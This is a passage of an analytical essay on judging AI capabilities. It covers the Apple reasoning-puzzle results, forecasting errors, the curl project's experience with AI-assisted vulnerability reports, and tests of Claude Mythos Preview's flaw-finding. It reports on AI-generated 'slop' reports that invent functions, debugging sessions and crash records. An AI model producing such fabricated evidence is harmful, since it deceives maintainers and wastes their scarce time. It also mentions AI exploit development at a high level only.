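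Shojaee and her co-authors tested a related idea by making DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most probable next token. It still collapsed, slightly earlier. That rules out random token choice as the main cause, but a model can make mistakes without randomness. Better evidence against the simple formula is that Claude sometimes failed earlier in a 12-disk puzzle than in a 10-disk one, and failed so quickly at River Crossing.

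Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks. He reported very high accuracy, but admits that he ran too few trials for reliable statistics. The program is also a standard exercise that the models had probably seen many times. Apple's researchers exclude tools because they want to measure reasoning, and compare this to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand. That is reasonable for their question, but someone who wants the puzzle solved would let the model write the program.

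Apple's findings about the 2025 models mostly survive these objections, but the suggestion of a fundamental barrier has held up less well. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested newer models on similar puzzles. On River Crossing, most still began to fail frequently somewhere between levels 2 and 6, but Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro stayed reliable throughout. The levels may not match Apple's puzzle sizes, so this isn't an exact retest, but those two models' success is hard to explain if reasoning models as a class can't handle such constraints. On a simulated Rubik's Cube, all the models solved the first three levels and only DeepSeek V3.2 solved the sixth.

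Researchers can have good reasons to keep studying older models. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) limited the Tower of Hanoi to eight disks, which avoids the objections about output length and unsolvable puzzles. It used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by then eight months old, because researchers can read that model's reasoning. Bowman found the same trade-off in the papers on BERT.

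### Forecasts that were too low

People who underestimate current systems will probably expect too little of the next ones, and researchers can check their forecasts against results. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events). In late 2025 it asked for forecasts of the best score any model would achieve on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

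The institute warns that the problems change, so later scores may be lower, though the forecast for 2026 will still resolve at 33% or more. The test is also very small. According to a reader's comment under the report, it had 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems in total, so GPT-5.2 solved only two that no model had solved before. The experts had in effect predicted two solved problems for 2026 and five for 2030. Their forecasts were clearly too low, but "five years early" exaggerates a difference of three problems.

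Another question was about the 80% time horizon, which the AI evaluation organisation METR defines as the length of software task that a model completes 80% of the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. In a survey that began in April 2026, when the record was 1.5 hours, the median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed. That exceeded only the public's forecast. A METR chart described in November shows the same model at 4 hours, which would exceed all three forecasts.

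The Forecasting Research Institute found the same error in an older tournament, from 2022. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants had assigned to the results models later achieved on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |

None of the experts' probabilities is embarrassing by itself, since events with a 21% chance happen often. The same advances in language models raised all three scores, so the results are closer to one large surprise than to three independent ones. If they had been independent, their joint probability would have been about 2% by the experts' forecasts and about 0.1% by the superforecasters'.

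Benjamin Todd, a member of the institute's current panel, scored his own forecasts and other people's in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of hard problems with known answers, by the end of 2026, but it scored 94% by September. He gives the best LiveCodeBench Pro score at the end of 2025 as 53% rather than 33%, perhaps because he used a different set of problems. Both figures are far above the experts' 14%.

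Todd blames part of his error on how he read benchmark scores. He now thinks a rise from 2% to 4%, which is a doubling, corresponds to a later rise from 10% to 20% rather than from 10% to 12%. Forecasts that add a few points each year will be too low while a score is climbing from near zero, though no score can keep doubling as it approaches 100%.

Todd also cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would not solve a major open mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. OpenAI claimed to have solved one of these in September 2026, but he notes that validation could take years, so it is too early to judge the forecast by that claim.

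### Forecasts that were too high

AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, predicted extremely fast progress. The following February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, so a year of predicted developments would take about 18 months. In July they raised the estimate to about 75%. Todd puts it at 70–90% and counts AI 2027 among the most accurate forecasts, because most others underestimated progress by more than AI 2027 overestimated it.

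The authors were grading their own work, and the result depends on how they combine the predictions. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories raises the February figure from 65% to 75%, though they consider that a worse measure. Their graph of time horizons also contained an error. Progress was 66% as fast as the published curve predicted, and 104% as fast as predicted by the curve they say they should have drawn. Critics can fairly use the lower figure, because readers saw the published curve.

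The scenario also overestimated some figures and underestimated others. It predicted that by mid-2025 the best model would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, but the best score was 74.5%. It predicted $18 billion in annualised revenue for the leading AI company, but OpenAI reached about $20 billion.

The AI Futures Project has since moved its forecasts later, then earlier. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous model had. Three months after that, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of results from new models.

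People can underestimate how well AI models will score on benchmarks and still expect too much useful work from them. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used data that OpenAI and Google released about their internal research tasks to estimate how long a task models could handle with an 80% success rate. His estimates were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Time horizons extrapolated from a general index of AI capability were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

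Part of this gap comes from a difference in units. METR measures how long a task takes a generally skilled programmer, and Naam acknowledges that an expert who knows the code may be up to ten times faster. A full tenfold difference would still leave a gap of three to four times. The rest could come from real work being messier or from the extrapolation, since METR hadn't measured those long horizons directly. Even so, a manager who planned around the benchmark figures would expect far too much.

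### What to report with a failure

Anyone who cites an AI failure should name the model and its date, say how hard the testers tried to get its best performance, and say whether anyone has repeated the test on a current model. The date also matters in trials of people using AI. METR's 2025 trial with software developers, for example, is evidence about the tools of early 2025.

The testers' effort matters because a capable model can easily fail a careless test. A failure after one prompt with no tools is much weaker evidence of a model's limits than a failure after several prompts with the ability to run code. Testers who deliberately withhold tools should say so, as Apple's testers did.

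If nobody has repeated the test on a newer model, we don't know whether the failure persists. Newer models are often better, but they may still have this particular fault. Repeating the test may take an afternoon for a puzzle or a short programming task.

A fair citation of Apple's result might read: "In 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with up to 64,000 tokens and no tools, usually failed River Crossing puzzles with three pairs. In a 2026 test on similar puzzles, most newer models still failed often, but Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro did not."

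## Measuring whether AI vulnerability reports are useful: the curl project, 2024 to 2026

Stenberg, curl's lead developer, has written about AI-assisted vulnerability reports since January 2024, when they were close to worthless. He was still publishing figures in November 2026, when he had more good reports than his team could comfortably handle. His record covers one project's dated failures and what followed them. A real flaw in curl matters because it has roughly thirty billion installations, including in phones, cars and televisions.

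The figures are easy to misread, because "AI found 45 vulnerabilities" could describe 45 guesses or 45 flaws that attackers were already using.

### Six stages from suspicion to attack

| Stage | What has happened | What a count at this stage leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | A person or tool suspects a flaw | Whether anything is wrong |
| Reproduced | Somebody has made the program misbehave as described | Whether the misbehaviour threatens anyone's security |
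| Confirmed | The maintainers accept it as a vulnerability | How serious it is |
| Rated | The maintainers have given it a severity | Whether an attack would work outside a laboratory |
| Fixed | The maintainers have merged a correction | Whether the correction is complete and users have installed it |
| Exploited | An attacker has used the flaw | How many other attacks nobody noticed |

The number of candidate vulnerabilities a tool reports mostly reflects how readily it flags code, since a tool that flagged every line would miss nothing. Reproducing the reported behaviour rules out pure invention. Stenberg wants every report to include a reproducer, a script his team can run to see the problem happen, and he notes that AI has made these much easier to write. But people often reproduce behaviour that curl's documentation already describes, which is not a vulnerability.

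The confirmation rate is the share of reported vulnerabilities that a project's maintainers accept as real. It is a better measure than a tool's own verdict. Mythos labelled five flaws in curl "confirmed", but the maintainers accepted one. Maintainers can change their verdicts too. In his *Daniel's week* letter of 18 April 2026, Stenberg describes confirming a seventh vulnerability for the next release, then deciding that it was only a bug.

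curl also issues its own CVE numbers, so the people who judge a report are the people who must do the work that follows. *a CVE dispute* (2026) describes the first formal challenge to one of their refusals. curl's check of a website's certificate could wrongly succeed if the address began with a dot, which the internet's naming system doesn't allow. The team fixed this in December 2025 but issued no CVE, because an attacker would already need privileges on the victim's machine. The reporter appealed to MITRE, which acts as referee in such disputes, and it sided with curl the following June. The report was accurate and it improved the program, yet it adds nothing to the CVE count.

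Most confirmed flaws never lead to a known attack. Jay Jacobs, Sasha Romanosky and two co-authors estimated in 2020 that attackers had exploited roughly one in twenty of the vulnerabilities published between 2009 and 2018. The true share may be higher, because some attacks go undetected. But a project that fixes 20 CVEs has probably not prevented 20 attacks, and each CVE creates update work for security teams around the world. Projects still fix flaws that may never be exploited, because nobody can reliably predict which ones attackers will choose.

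### The break-even point

Let $p$ be the chance that a report is real, $V$ the value to the project of having that flaw fixed, and $c$ the cost of checking the report. On average, a report is worth

$$pV - c$$

so checking it pays only if $p$ exceeds $c/V$.

Stenberg wrote in July 2025 that each report occupied three or four of the seven people on curl's security team for half an hour to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 person-hours in total. Suppose a typical report takes 3 person-hours, and the team would be willing to spend 40 to find and fix a real vulnerability itself. The break-even confirmation rate is then 3/40, or 7.5%. The 40-hour figure is invented, but the two confirmation rates below are curl's own.

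| Situation | Chance that a report is real | Hours to check it | Break-even | Average gain per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 5% | 3 | 7.5% | −1 hour |
| April 2026, same checking time | 15.5% | 3 | 7.5% | +3.2 hours |
| April 2026, longer checking time | 15.5% | 8 | 20% | −1.8 hours |

The last row matters because better reports take longer to check. Stenberg puts the work at "hours to days per issue" in his October 2026 slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*. A maintainer can quickly reject a report if the function it describes doesn't exist, but a subtle, mostly correct report needs careful study. So the team can end up worse off even if the confirmation rate triples.

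Reports that turn out to be ordinary bugs have some value too. If 30% of reports lead to a bug fix worth 10 hours, that adds 3 hours per report, and the loss in the last row becomes a gain of 1.2 hours. The result also depends heavily on $V$. A team that valued a fix at 100 hours would have found the reports worth reading even at the 5% rate of early 2025.

For curl, most of $V$ goes to users and nearly all of $c$ falls on a few maintainers. A large volume of reports can therefore be good for the world even if answering them makes the maintainers miserable.

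### Invented reports

curl began paying rewards for vulnerability reports in 2019, an arrangement called a bug bounty. Rubbish reports had never been a big problem, Stenberg wrote in January 2024 in *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, but language models were now producing ones that looked plausible. TechSpot's *AI-generated bug reports are becoming a big waste of time for developers* describes a report that mixed details of old security problems into a new one with no connection to reality. In a case that The Stack covered, the code containing the supposed flaw wasn't in curl at all, and Stenberg told the reporter that it seemed odd to complain about code he had written himself.

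People call such reports AI slop. Stenberg's slides show one that names a nonexistent function and includes a made-up debugging session, crash and register contents. The fabricated session is the worst part, because a crash record normally persuades a maintainer that a report has passed the second stage.

By May 2025 Stenberg had lost patience. The curl team required reporters to state whether they had used AI, and immediately banned anyone who submitted slop. Stenberg said the project had still not received a single valid security report made with AI help.

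This distrust fitted the evidence. If almost no reports of a certain kind are real, $pV$ is close to zero and almost all the time spent on them is wasted. The team could only act on the AI use it could recognise, so the record was probably a little unfair to AI. Someone who used it carefully and rewrote the result would have looked like any other reporter.

The reports Stenberg identified as AI slop explain only part of the fall in curl's confirmation rate. In early July 2025 he counted about 20% of the year's submissions as slop and about 5% as genuine vulnerabilities. The confirmation rate in 2024 had been around 15%. If slop had replaced a fifth of the submissions and the rest had stayed as good as before, the rate would have fallen to about 12%, not 5%. Either human reports had also become worse, or many reports that seemed human were AI-generated. Stenberg suspected some of both. His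 letter of 16 May 2025 mentions four reports from one week. One was slop, two others led to bug fixes, and none was a vulnerability.

In January 2024, Stenberg accepted that AI might one day find real flaws, but he had no good example. He suspected that even a small human check would make such tools much better.

### The first accurate reports

On 11 August 2025, curl received a report from the team behind Big Sleep, an AI agent that Google built to search for unknown vulnerabilities. The flaw was real and received the identifier CVE-2025-9086. Stenberg called it the first report to curl that seemed to have used AI accurately, though he didn't know how much of the work people had done.

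One success by a Google team is weak evidence about anonymous reporters on a bounty site. The next cases were more informative because they came from individuals with commercial tools. In September a security researcher, Joshua Rogers, sent curl a list of more than 200 possible problems, followed by lists of 47 and 158. He had found most of the problems in the first list with ZeroPath, an AI-powered code analyser. Stanislav Fort of AISLE, a company with its own AI analysis system, reported a vulnerability that the curl team confirmed, and sent about twenty more possible issues.

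The team merged about 50 separate fixes from Rogers's first list, roughly a quarter of it. Many of the remaining items were minor points that the maintainers didn't think worth changing, and some were false positives, but most weren't invented. One problem he reported was real, but an attacker couldn't reach it because the surrounding feature was already broken. The report received no CVE, but the team removed the feature, which made the program safer.

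curl was a demanding place to try this. The project already ran several conventional analysers and fixed everything they flagged. It also used fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge amounts of odd input to see whether it breaks. The new tools still found things, such as a memory leak more than ten years old and a piece of code that violated the specification of telnet, an early protocol for controlling remote computers. Stenberg thought they did well partly because they read the source directly. A conventional analyser needs a working build of the program, and nobody can build every possible combination of curl's options.

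The programmer Simon Willison found the result especially notable because Stenberg had complained so loudly before. Praise from someone with good reason to be annoyed is better evidence than praise from a vendor. But Stenberg called the new analysers more an evolution than a revolution, and curl normally fixes several hundred bugs per release. By May 2026, ZeroPath, AISLE's system and OpenAI's Codex Security had led to 200 to 300 fixes and probably a dozen or more CVEs.

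Meanwhile the public inbox was as bad as ever. Stenberg's letters for three weeks in December 2025 give these figures for HackerOne, the website through which curl received reports:

| Letter | Reports | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| 13 December | 6 | 1 |
| 20 December | 12 | 0 |
| 27 December | 9 | 1 |

That is 2 of 27, or about 7%. Yet in the first of those weeks, all three vulnerabilities awaiting publication had come from AI-powered tools. Someone could conclude that AI reports were useless by looking only at the inbox, or that they were useful by looking only at those three vulnerabilities. At that point, it was more useful to ask who had checked the output before sending it than whether the reporter had used AI.

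### Why the bounty failed

The bounty had paid over $90,000 for 81 real problems by July 2025, or about $1,100 each. If producing a report takes $5 worth of somebody's time, sending it is profitable on average whenever its chance of success is above about 0.5%. The team in the earlier example needs a chance of 7.5% for a report to be worth reading. Reporters therefore have a reason to send reports that fall between these two thresholds, even though they aren't worth the team's time, and language models have made such reports very easy to write.

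Stenberg considered charging a refundable fee, which would have meant reporters needed a higher chance of being right to break even, but he thought a fee was hostile for an open project. Instead, curl ended the bounty on 31 January 2026. In the announcement, which LWN covered, Stenberg blamed AI slop, worse reports from humans, and people who would rather find fault with curl than help improve it.

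He had doubted that ending the payments would be enough to stop the slop, since many of the people sending it sincerely believed they were helping. Two weeks later, in his letter of 12 February, he noted fewer reports but also some slop in the new inbox. The project had moved its reporting to GitHub when it ended the payments, but GitHub's system suited it badly, and it returned to HackerOne in March.

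### Many accurate reports

Most of the reports that came in from March were good, and almost all were written with AI. Stenberg put the confirmation rate in April at 15–16%, slightly above the 2024 level. Elektroniktidningen's *Nödrop* (2026) adds that about another 30% were lesser bugs, and that reports were arriving about once a day, compared with once every 50 hours in 2025.

Stenberg told Elektroniktidningen, in *New problem*, that the main reason for the improvement was better tools. HackerOne had done nothing new that could explain it, and many other projects saw the same change, including some that don't use HackerOne. The end of the bounty probably explains some of the improvement, since removing the reward should drive away people who are guessing for money. But curl changed its rewards and its platform within weeks of each other while AI models were improving, so its own record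 isn't enough to determine how much.

The number of published curl vulnerabilities rose quickly. *more views on curl vulnerabilities* (2025) counted 167 in the project's history up to July 2025. The total reached 188 in May 2026 and 215 in early September, according to Stenberg, and the October release added 22 more. curl therefore published 21 new ones in the first ten months and 49 in the next five. In April, Stenberg guessed that curl might publish close to 50 in 2026, and before mid-year he raised that to at least 60.

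A rising count doesn't mean that curl was getting less safe. Some of these flaws had been there for years, and people now report less serious problems too. Twenty years ago, they reported only the most serious ones, and developers quietly fixed the rest as bugs.

Nearly all of curl's recent flaws were minor, which would support the objection that AI finds only trivial ones, but an AI tool found a serious flaw in September 2026. Stenberg had noted in the spring that every vulnerability of the last few years was LOW or MEDIUM, the bottom two of curl's four severity levels, and that the last HIGH one was published in October 2023. On 15 September, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a HIGH one, found with the company's new OSS-Scanner. During certain uploads, curl kept using memory after releasing it, and a malicious server could fill that memory with its own instructions. The curl team confirmed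 the flaw within hours and moved the next release two weeks earlier.

Even so, a flaw's severity doesn't determine how likely an attack is to succeed. For this attack to work, the victim must upload a file of about the right size to the attacker's server, and the attacker must know the victim's processor type and predict the memory layout. Stenberg expected most attempts to end in a crash.

### Too many to read

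The maintainers' problem was now the number of reports. In late spring, Stenberg wrote that he was spending almost all his days on security reports and that his wife had expressed concern about his hours for the first time. In July, curl accepted no vulnerability reports except from paying customers. The maintainers came back rested and knew of no emergencies during the break. The lack of known emergencies is weak evidence that the delay was harmless, because attackers don't announce the vulnerabilities they find. Stenberg said it was too early to tell.

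By October reports were arriving even faster. Stenberg's letter of 24 October describes about ten new reports a day over a weekend and the following days. At 3 hours each, that is 30 hours of checking per day for a small team, most of whom have other jobs. The formula $pV - c$ treats each report separately, so it doesn't account for a full queue, where reading one report means leaving another unread. Even a report above the break-even point can then be a poor use of time. From 26 October curl asked people to report all LOW and MEDIUM flaws in public, partly so that outsiders could help to assess them. Stenberg conceded that this gives attackers more time to use a flaw.

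Many of the reports were duplicates, because people were running similar tools on the same code. Maintainers have to spend time recognising a duplicate, and it doesn't lead to a new fix. But if two strangers find the same flaw within a week, an attacker could too, so the fix becomes more urgent. Elektroniktidningen quotes Willy Tarreau, who maintains the network program HAProxy, as saying that there is little point in keeping a flaw secret if widely available tools can find it again the next day.

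In late October curl signed up for OSS-Scanner, which checks open-source projects on Anthropic's machines. On 5 November the project received a single email reporting 45 vulnerabilities, as Stenberg recounts in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026). Anthropic's analysis rated 44 of them LOW and one MEDIUM. The curl team confirmed 5 as vulnerabilities and judged 36 to be bugs but not vulnerabilities.

Critics could call that an 11% success rate, and Anthropic could reply that 41 of the 45, or 91%, pointed to a real problem in the code. Both figures are correct. The 11% figure is the right one for judging whether AI can recognise a security problem, and the 91% figure is the right one for judging whether it can read code. Stenberg thinks AI is great at finding bugs but still weak at telling which ones threaten security. He adds that human reporters are bad at this too.

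Between the April figure of 15–16% and the later 11%, the team raised its bar for LOW vulnerabilities, because models kept constructing strange combinations of options that no real application would use. People also produced the batches in different ways, so the lower percentage does not show that AI had got worse. In June, for example, an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits spent a week on curl in cooperation with OpenAI and produced 22 issues, of which the team was treating one as a confirmed vulnerability.

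### "Ignore the slop"

In October 2026, Stenberg published *ignore the slop* in answer to the many people who still tell him to ignore AI-generated reports. Made-up reports had practically vanished since the spring, but he wrote that a sizeable share of users believe curl still suffers from them. He no longer calls the reports he receives "slop", because they are typically accurate, though much too long.

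Some of these people, like the researchers who applied 2017 results to newer language models, are treating an old failure as a present limit. Their view of the reports curl received was accurate in 2024 and for most of 2025, and many of them probably got it from Stenberg's angry posts.

Others object to AI on ethical grounds, and better reports don't resolve those objections. Stenberg thinks people can fairly hold that view. But ethical objections don't justify leaving a proven flaw unfixed, because the users it would harm had no say in how someone found it. Stenberg also has contracts with customers who pay for secure releases.

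Stenberg wrote that curl had received hundreds of reports in the preceding months and that AI had played some part in every one, so ignoring AI reports would now mean ignoring every report. In early 2025, maintainers had good reason to expect a report that looked AI-written to be rubbish. When all the reports look AI-written, including the good ones, maintainers can't use that to decide which to read first. A working reproducer or the reporter's past record is a far better guide.

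### What one project cannot show

curl is unusual in ways that push in both directions. Its code is old and heavily checked, so the same tools would probably find more, and worse, in a neglected project. Such a project may also have nobody to read the reports. Stenberg works on curl full-time and answers quickly, and the project's fame attracts people who want to find a flaw in it.

His figures also cover only the reports curl received, so they omit the scans that found nothing and what the finders spent on computing. Nobody ran a comparison in which skilled people searched the same code for the same number of hours without AI. So curl's record can show that AI-assisted reports lead to real fixes, but not that AI is the cheapest way to get them.

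Maintainers of other projects have reported the same change. When Stenberg asked on the social network Mastodon in April 2026, people from at least 27 other projects, including Firefox, Python, git, Wireshark and the Linux kernel, said they had seen it too. He called the poll unscientific, and maintainers who had noticed no change had little reason to reply. Still, the replies make it unlikely that the improvement was limited to curl. The poll gives no confirmation rates, though, and a project that confirms 2% of its reports is in a very different position from one that confirms 15%.

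### Flaws planted on purpose

Nobody can tell from these records how many flaws the tools missed. If a tool finds five vulnerabilities in curl, those could be nearly all the vulnerabilities there or a tiny fraction. One remedy is to plant flaws in the code and count how many the tools find.

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), run by the American defence research agency DARPA, planted flaws in several open-source programs, including curl. In the final, held in August 2025, the competing systems had to find and repair the flaws without human help. If a system finds five of six planted flaws, its detection rate for flaws of that kind is 83%, a rate that cannot be calculated from a count of real discoveries.

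Stenberg found the flaws planted in the curl tasks rather crude. In one, the organisers had added support for an invented protocol, misspelled "totallyfineprotocl", whose code tried to write to an invalid memory address. Another copied text of any length into a space of 64 bytes. He suspected that lots of modern tools would find them. Real flaws in curl tend to come from interactions between old pieces of code that each look reasonable, so a high score on the planted flaws may be weak evidence that a tool can find real ones.

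Planted flaws also make false positives hard to count. curl had many bugs that nobody had planted, and a correct report of one could look like a false alarm unless somebody checked it by hand.

Somebody told Stenberg afterwards that the general idea had been to reintroduce flaws that the projects had already fixed. Those flaws are realistic, but each has a public description and fix, so there would be a serious risk that a model had seen them in training. A fairer test would use new flaws, written by someone who knows curl well and modelled on those the team has recently confirmed. The maintainers are best able to write them, but they are busy reading reports.

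## Testing the objections to Claude Mythos Preview

Stenberg was one of many people who doubted Claude Mythos Preview after Anthropic announced it in April 2026. Some said that small, cheap models could find the same flaws, or that the announcement was marketing. Others said that finding flaws had never been the hard part, that Mythos worked only in laboratories, or that only experts could use it. There is now some evidence on all five objections, though much of it comes from companies with something to sell.

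### What outsiders could check in April

In *Project Glasswing*, its announcement of 7 April 2026, Anthropic said that Mythos had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It also claimed that AI models could now beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting such flaws. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave about fifty organisations access so that they could fix their software before attackers had a similar model.

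*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic searched for vulnerabilities. Each agent received a program, its source code and a short request to find a vulnerability, and could run the program to test suspected flaws. The researchers assigned each agent a different file, starting with those Mythos rated most likely to contain flaws. A final agent discarded reports of trivial problems.

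Outsiders could examine only a handful of the results, because more than 99% of the flaws Mythos had found were still unfixed and publishing the details would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues admitted that this made some of their claims "difficult to verify". The flaws that outsiders could examine included a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg, and a 17-year-old one in FreeBSD, another operating system, that let an attacker take complete control of a machine.

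Anthropic published hashes of some findings in April. A hash is a short string calculated from a document, and changing one character of the document produces a different string. When Anthropic later reveals a finding, anyone can compare its hash with the published one to check that the text hasn't changed since April. But a hash doesn't show whether a report is correct, so outsiders couldn't use the hashes to work out how many of the findings were real.

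Carlini and colleagues projected the severity of most of the "thousands" of vulnerabilities from 198 reports reviewed by experts hired by Anthropic. The experts agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of those reports. Carlini and colleagues estimated that, if this rate held for the rest, Mythos had found over a thousand critical vulnerabilities and thousands more of high severity. *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, called what Anthropic had shown a "highlight reel" and said that nobody outside knew how often Mythos flagged code that was fine. The 89% figure doesn't show this, because it measures agreement about severity.

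VulnCheck, a security company, searched the public records and found 75 CVEs that mentioned Anthropic. Forty credited its researchers, and only one named Project Glasswing. These low counts are weak evidence against the claim that Mythos found thousands of flaws. Developers normally fix a flaw before anyone publishes it, so the public records would have been nearly empty at that stage whether Mythos had found thousands or a few dozen.

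### "Small models find the same bugs"

Stanislav Fort, whose company AISLE sells one of the AI systems that had already searched curl, responded within two days in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. He gave small, cheap models the relevant code for flaws from Anthropic's announcement. For the FreeBSD flaw, he supplied only the faulty function, and told the models that it handled network data and which value came from outside. All eight models found the flaw, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens.

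The OpenBSD flaw was much harder. Only one of the eight models, GPT-OSS-120b, explained it in full. Another, Qwen3 32B, described the FreeBSD flaw well but called the OpenBSD code secure.

Fort wrote that his test did not show that small models could find these flaws on their own. The FreeBSD kernel has roughly 35,000 files, so anyone who gives a model the right function has already done most of the searching. He argued that a well-designed system would narrow the search in the same way, and that the system therefore matters more than the model.

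A reader, Chase Brower, then gave one of the small models the repaired FreeBSD function, and it still reported a vulnerability. Fort responded by testing six models three times each on both versions. The models caught the flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty code, but they also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. GPT-OSS-120b was right every time, and three of the others were wrong about the repaired code every time.

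False alarms matter so much because most code is fine. Let $\pi$ be the share of functions that contain a flaw, $d$ the share of flaws that a tool catches, and $f$ the share of sound functions that it wrongly flags. The share of its alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose one function in 1,000 is flawed and the tool catches every flaw. If its false-positive rate $f$ is 12/18, it raises about 667 alarms per 1,000 functions, one of which is real.

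| Share of sound functions wrongly flagged | Alarms per 1,000 functions | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 67% (12 of 18) | 667 | 0.15% |
| 5% | 51 | 2% |
| 1% | 11 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 2 | 50% |

The first row is probably too pessimistic about these models. All 18 runs used one function, which looks almost the same as the faulty version, and the models may wrongly flag ordinary code less often. But even if a tool wrongly flagged only 1% of sound functions, ten out of eleven of its alarms would be false.

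To do better, a tool needs a check that doesn't depend on the model's own judgment. Anthropic's agents try to make a program misbehave, and a separate tool, AddressSanitizer, detects whether the program has used memory wrongly. Carlini and colleagues report that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 112 Firefox bugs that were sent to Mozilla, and that all of them were real. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that Mozilla confirmed only 22 of the 112 as security bugs, so the check filters out imaginary bugs but not real ones that don't threaten security.

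Semgrep, which also sells security tools, repeated Fort's experiment but gave the models less help. Its *Needles and haystacks* (2026) describes a test of five models, including three leading commercial ones, on the same OpenBSD and FreeBSD flaws. Each model had eight attempts at each flaw with the whole file, then eight more with only the faulty function. No model completely explained a flaw in any of the 80 whole-file attempts. In three of those attempts, a model named the right function as its main finding and explained part of the problem.

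The models did far better with single functions. All three commercial models recognised the flaw in the FreeBSD function in every attempt. On the OpenBSD function, Opus 4.6 gave a full explanation once and a partial one seven times, while Gemini 3.1 Pro failed all eight times. Semgrep concluded that the hard part is finding the right place to look, and accused Fort of practically describing the answer in his prompts.

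Eight attempts are too few to show that a model can't find a flaw. A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts would still fail all eight 43% of the time. Anthropic ran Mythos about a thousand times over OpenBSD for under $20,000, and its agents could run the code. Semgrep gave its models a simple request to find the vulnerability in a file. Neither company that tested the other models also tested Mythos, so neither result compares them with it under equal conditions.

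Fort then built a simple whole-file scanner, described in *System Over Model*. For each file, a cheap model writes a security briefing, uses it to look for flaws, and reviews its own findings several times. Six models found the FreeBSD flaw in a 1,653-line file in 13 of 18 runs. After the repair, they reported it in only 1 of 18 runs. A better harness overcame much of the problem, so Semgrep's poor whole-file results don't show a fixed limit of cheap models.

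The 1 in 18 figure counts only reports of that one repaired flaw, so it isn't a general false alarm rate. Fort had also tuned his prompts for memory errors, the kind of flaw he already knew was there. His scan of all 35,000 files is more informative. Hundreds of findings passed the scanner's own review, and Fort's team examined the 30 to 40 most promising with the help of stronger AI tools. Several were real bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one, and the project's security team was investigating a memory error about 26 years old. The computing for all of this cost under $100, not counting anyone's time.

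Cheap models can therefore find some flaws of the same kind, if people build a good system around them and check the results. Fort concedes that his scanner would probably miss many of the flaws that AISLE's main system has found. His company sells such a system, so it benefits from his conclusion that the system matters more than the model. Semgrep also benefits from its advice to combine models with conventional filtering. But both companies published their prompts, so others can repeat the tests.

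None of this covers exploits, which Anthropic considers the bigger advance. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that they were most concerned by Mythos's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks. Fort's small models outlined in general terms how to exploit the FreeBSD flaw, but none found Mythos's way around the main obstacle, and nobody tested the alternatives the models suggested.

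### "It is marketing"

The scan of curl is the best evidence that Anthropic oversold Mythos. Stenberg accepted an offer of access, but after weeks of delay somebody else ran the model on curl's 178,000 lines of code and sent him a report. The security team spent several hours on the five "confirmed" vulnerabilities and accepted one, of low severity, according to *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*. Of the other four, three described behaviour that curl's documentation already covers and one was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty bugs that it didn't class as vulnerabilities, with almost no false positives.

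Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos found more advanced flaws than earlier AI tools, though he allowed that it might be slightly better, or much better on other code. He also pointed out that the earlier tools had easier bugs to find. Three AI systems had already searched curl thoroughly, so a later tool could look much worse than the first even if it was just as good. For example, if curl had contained 100 findable flaws and four tools had each found 60% of whatever was left, they would have found 60, 24, about 10 and about 4.

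The scan was also a poor test of what Mythos can do at its best. According to the report, the model checked each suspected flaw by rereading the source, while Anthropic's own agents also ran the program. Curl published 49 vulnerabilities over the next five months, so the scan probably missed many.

The results for Firefox were very different. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that Mythos identified 271 security bugs that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

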